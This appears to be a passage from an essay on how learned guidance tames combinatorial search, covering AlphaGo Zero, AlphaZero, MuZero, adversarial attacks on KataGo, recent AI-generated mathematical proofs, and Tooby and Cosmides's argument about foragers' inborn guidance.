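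In a real search, the later looks at B go deeper. The program uses the same formula to pick one of the opponent's replies, then a reply to that, and so on until it reaches a new position, which it evaluates. AlphaGo Zero took 1,600 looks for each move of its training games. Go has about 244 trillion possible continuations six moves ahead, so even if all 1,600 looks had ended at that depth, the program would have examined only one in 150 billion.

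The program plays both sides of a game in this way and then trains its network on that game. Gradient training shifts the network's probabilities towards the shares of looks, here 15%, 80%, 5% and 0%, and its estimates towards the outcome of the game. The next search therefore starts with better probabilities and estimates, and produces better examples for the next round of training.

The network starts with random weights, so its guidance to the search is worthless at first, but two things help it improve. Near the end of a game, the search reaches finished positions, which the rules can score exactly, so the network can learn to judge those first and then positions a few moves earlier. The program also plays against itself. Because its opponent is equally weak, it wins as often as it loses, and even slightly better moves affect the results. A beginner playing Lee Sedol would lose every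 game and get no clue about which of its moves were less bad, as with the lock that gives no sign until every dial is right.

### Games, computation and results

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. A person playing five games a day would need about 2,700 years to play 4.9 million. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the strongest version that had learned from people.

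Silver and colleagues also measured how well the larger network played without search, choosing the move it gave the highest probability. Its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With search, its rating was 5,185. The network had therefore learned to pick good moves without looking ahead, but it still needed search to play at its best.

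A year later the same group published AlphaZero, a version that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with nearly identical settings. For chess, it trained for nine hours on 44 million games that it generated on 5,000 specialised processors. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. Lighthill was right that a general search needs guidance specific to the game, but a general learning rule could supply it.

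### Marcus's objection

Silver and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero as a step towards learning from a blank slate. Gary Marcus denied this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), because the program's designers had built in the tree search, the rules of Go, and a convolutional network suited to a grid. They had also used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value to turn each training example into eight. Marcus concluded that machines need more inborn structure, such as ways of representing objects, places and causes.

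Marcus is right about what the designers supplied, but none of it is Go strategy. The rules fit on a page and contain nothing about which shapes are strong or when to abandon a group of stones. The search works equally well in chess. The symmetries were unnecessary, since AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero without using them.

The rules on Marcus's list are a frame in almost exactly Tooby and Cosmides's sense. They specify what kinds of things there are, which actions are possible, what the goal is and how to tell success from failure. AlphaZero did not have to discover that the colour of the stones matters and the grain of the wooden board does not. The argument therefore fails for AlphaZero's choice among known moves, but AlphaZero's success is little evidence of how a learner could come to divide the world into moves in the first place.

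DeepMind's MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2019, narrowed this gap. AlphaZero used the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, whereas MuZero had to learn to predict the effects of moves. Its network turns the position into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after each action. Training only requires these numbers to support good predictions of the next move, the reward and the final result, so they need not describe the board and can leave out whatever makes no difference to those predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it in Go, and set records across 57 Atari video games. The programmers still gave it a list of actions, and it still got the legal moves and the final result from the real game.

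Learned guidance can also fail badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a free Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it was poor at Go in general. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned its trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program. He slowly encircled one of the program's groups while distracting it elsewhere, and it did not respond until it was too late. The millions of games such a program plays against itself evidently included too few positions of this kind for it to learn that they were dangerous. This is a limit on what it had learned, though unfamiliar tricks can trap people too.

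### A game without a list of moves

A Go player chooses each move from at most 361 points, whereas a mathematician has infinitely many options for the next line of a proof. In the ancient proof that there are infinitely many primes, the prover takes a finite list that supposedly contains every prime, multiplies the primes together and adds 1. The resulting number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so it must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. The statement being proved doesn't mention a product, and the prover could have introduced infinitely many other numbers instead.

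A proof does share one advantage with a game of Go, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaProof used AlphaZero's method, with Lean's checks in place of the rules of the game. In 2024 AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

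Two years later, AI was solving problems that had defeated professional mathematicians for decades. One of them was a conjecture that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. It concerns quantities that depend on a string of bits, such as

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃,

where each x is 0 or 1. Flipping bit 4 always changes f by 0.5. Flipping bit 1 changes it by 0.2, but only if bit 2 is 1. The influence of a bit is the square of the change, averaged over all possible strings, so it is 0.25 for bit 4, 0.02 for bits 1 and 2, and 0.01 for bit 3. The conjecture is that if f stays between 0 and 1, varies a fair amount and multiplies only a few bits together at a time, then some bit must have a substantial influence, however long the string is.

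The conjecture matters for quantum computing because a quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a quantity of this sort. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can estimate that chance by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential of the rest, and stopping when the remaining bits hardly matter. So on most random strings, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer.

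In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the company's research system ran several copies of an unreleased Anthropic model and, on the third day, had a complete proof that Lean accepted. The company then set the system to work on related problems, and in the process the system strengthened the result twice. The proof extends ideas from earlier papers by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, among others. Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that human experts have since understood the argument and written their own exposition. He does not know how much the company's system contributed and how much the model did.

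OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, implies that waves can focus very sharply only briefly. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had settled the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle in all directions. 张 (2026) reports in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* that the proof depends on a new auxiliary equation. The prover had to introduce this equation, like the number in the proof about primes.

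Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and then proved a central conjecture about arithmetic circuits. OpenAI proved the same conjecture later that day.

### How the provers search

The developers have disclosed much less about these searches than DeepMind did about AlphaZero's. The fullest account covers the results that OpenAI released on 6 October. The model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens.

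Even 20 million tokens can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. A model that chooses among 100,000 tokens at each step can write 10²⁵ different five-token sequences, and one of the October proofs is 199 pages long. The model must have avoided nearly all possible texts without writing them. It also doesn't seem to need a hand-built tree search. OpenAI reported that one of its models, which disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points in a plane, was a general-purpose reasoning model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies.

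Unlike in AlphaProof, Lean served here to certify finished arguments. OpenAI's model produced its proof of local smoothing on 18 October, and the Lean version followed the next day. For an earlier set of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also describes finding the arguments first, for about $2,000 worth of tokens, and then translating them into Lean. The rules of Go, by contrast, constrain every step of AlphaGo Zero's search.

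It may have been more important in training. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI did not disclose how it trained the model. He suggests that the system may be a clever use of Lean and artificial data that would not work where answers can't be checked. Nobody outside the company can rule this out. If he is right, that would explain how the model acquired its guidance, but the guidance would be no less effective. AlphaZero also learned from checkable results.

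A checker is useful only if someone has stated the right goal. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Checking the statement is usually far easier than finding or reading the proof. The 199-page proof was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

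Unlike AlphaZero, the models had already learned a great deal from people, because their training text contained centuries of definitions, theorems and good arguments that divide mathematics into useful concepts. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that people also still set the agenda and supply initial strategies. Much of the frame therefore came from people. But the new proofs were not in the training text. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem she had worked on for years. She found the paper horribly written, but its central construction was completely new to her. Since the proof surprised someone who knew the problem so well, imitation of human mathematicians can't fully explain it.

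### Searches that stay hard

Even with good guidance, some searches require sifting through enormous numbers of candidates. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is, roughly, the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. Curves of high rank are extremely rare. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that people using AI have examined about 10¹⁹ curves and found three with a rank of at least 32. All the record curves come from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies devised in 2006. One of the searchers has since found other surfaces that work as well as the one Elkies used, but nobody seems to know a method that would produce curves of ever higher rank.

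The November result about circuits shows that some shortcuts do not exist. In a table of numbers with 20 rows and 20 columns, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pick one number from each row so that no two share a column. The 20 numbers in each selection can be multiplied together. Adding half of these products and subtracting the other half, according to a certain rule, gives the determinant, which the elimination method that solves parity puzzles finds in a few thousand steps. Adding all of them gives the permanent. Anthropic and OpenAI proved that no general formula built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the table's size. Both problems have the same list of products, so its length does not indicate which one has a shortcut.

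But researchers can also be too pessimistic. For decades most of them believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that a certain kind of logic puzzle takes exponentially long in the worst case. In October OpenAI's models disproved it with a method whose running time, as Aaronson describes it, grows roughly like e^(n/√log n) for n unknowns. That is slower than exponential growth, but the method would still take far too long on large puzzles of the hardest kind. Engineers routinely solve puzzles of this type with many thousands of unknowns, because the ones that come up in chip design are seldom the hardest. Tooby and Cosmides similarly needed to show that a forager's problems are hard, not just that there are many possible actions.

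### What a forager lacks

Cosmides and Tooby's claim that a domain-general system must evaluate every alternative it can define is false. Samuels pointed out that having access to everything does not require searching through it, and AlphaZero is a working example in which a general learning rule produced the guidance for the search. Having 100 possible actions each minute does not prevent a person from learning to ignore most of them in the same way.

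But a forager would have much more trouble learning such guidance. Every game of Go ends with a definite winner, and Lean either accepts or rejects a proof. A forager who shares meat with a cousin gets no such clear result in her lifetime. She may notice that her cousin is grateful, but she would need a prior reason to treat gratitude as a sign of success.

Failure also did these programs almost no harm. AlphaGo Zero played both sides, so it lost 4.9 million games before its 100–0 victory. OpenAI's model made no progress on about nine-tenths of its problems, which wasted only computing time. A forager who eats the wrong mushroom may die. Like the programs, she can test some actions without carrying them out, but only if she already knows roughly what would happen. AlphaZero was given the rules it needed to predict the results of its moves, while MuZero needed an enormous number of games to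 learn a substitute.

Many of a forager's skills are closer to Go. A child who throws stones at a tree sees at once how far she has missed and loses nothing by missing, so she could learn to throw well by a general method. She could not learn to keep away from leopards or avoid sex with close relatives in the same way, because the mistakes are deadly or the harm shows up too late to learn from. Tooby and Cosmides's case for inborn guidance is much stronger for these problems than for throwing, even though all of them involve a combinatorial explosion of possible movements.
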